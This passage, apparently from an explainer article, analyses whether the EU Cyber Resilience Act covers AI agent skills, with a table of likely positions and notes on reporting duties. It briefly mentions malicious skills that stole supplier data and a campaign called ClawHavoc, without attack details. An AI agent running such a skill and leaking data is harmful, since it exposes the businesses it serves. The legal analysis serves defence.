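Since 11 September 2026, the act has required manufacturers to warn their national response team of an actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours and to send a fuller notification within 72 hours. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, and the rest of the act applies from 11 December 2027, according to Constantin.

The act governs products, not how a company deploys them. It therefore does not require the broker to report that a skill stole supplier data, although data protection law or a contract may.

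The EU Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, does not mention agent skills, so whether it covers them depends on its general definitions. It covers products with digital elements that a business supplies on the EU market, even free of charge, and defines software as computer code. Its recitals, which help courts interpret the rules, exclude open-source software that its maker does not monetise. They also state that hosting software on an open repository does not by itself count as supplying it.

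| Case | Likely position | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells a skill that contains scripts | Probably covered | Whether the skill is a separate product or part of the agent |
| A company sells a skill that contains only written instructions | Unclear | Whether instructions in ordinary language can count as computer code |
| An author gives away an open-source skill and earns nothing from it | Probably outside the act | When paid support or a related product makes the activity commercial |
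| A registry only hosts other people's skills | Probably outside the act | Whether selling, promoting or bundling skills makes the registry a supplier |
| A vendor sells an agent that customers install | Covered as a manufacturer | How far its duties extend to skills that other people wrote |
| A company uses skills internally | No duties for that use | Whether including a skill in a product for customers changes this |

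These are interpretations of general definitions and not rulings on skills. A business that sells skills or runs a commercial registry in the EU should get legal advice before December 2027, and sooner about the reporting duty.

Even a broad reading would do little against a campaign like ClawHavoc, because criminals who publish malicious skills will not report themselves. The 24-hour duty is more relevant to honest vendors whose products have flaws, but it begins only once attackers are exploiting a flaw. A vendor that learned of a flaw like Plugin4Shell from a researcher, with no sign of an attack, would not have to send the warning. Customers who want to hear about such flaws sooner should require this in their contracts.
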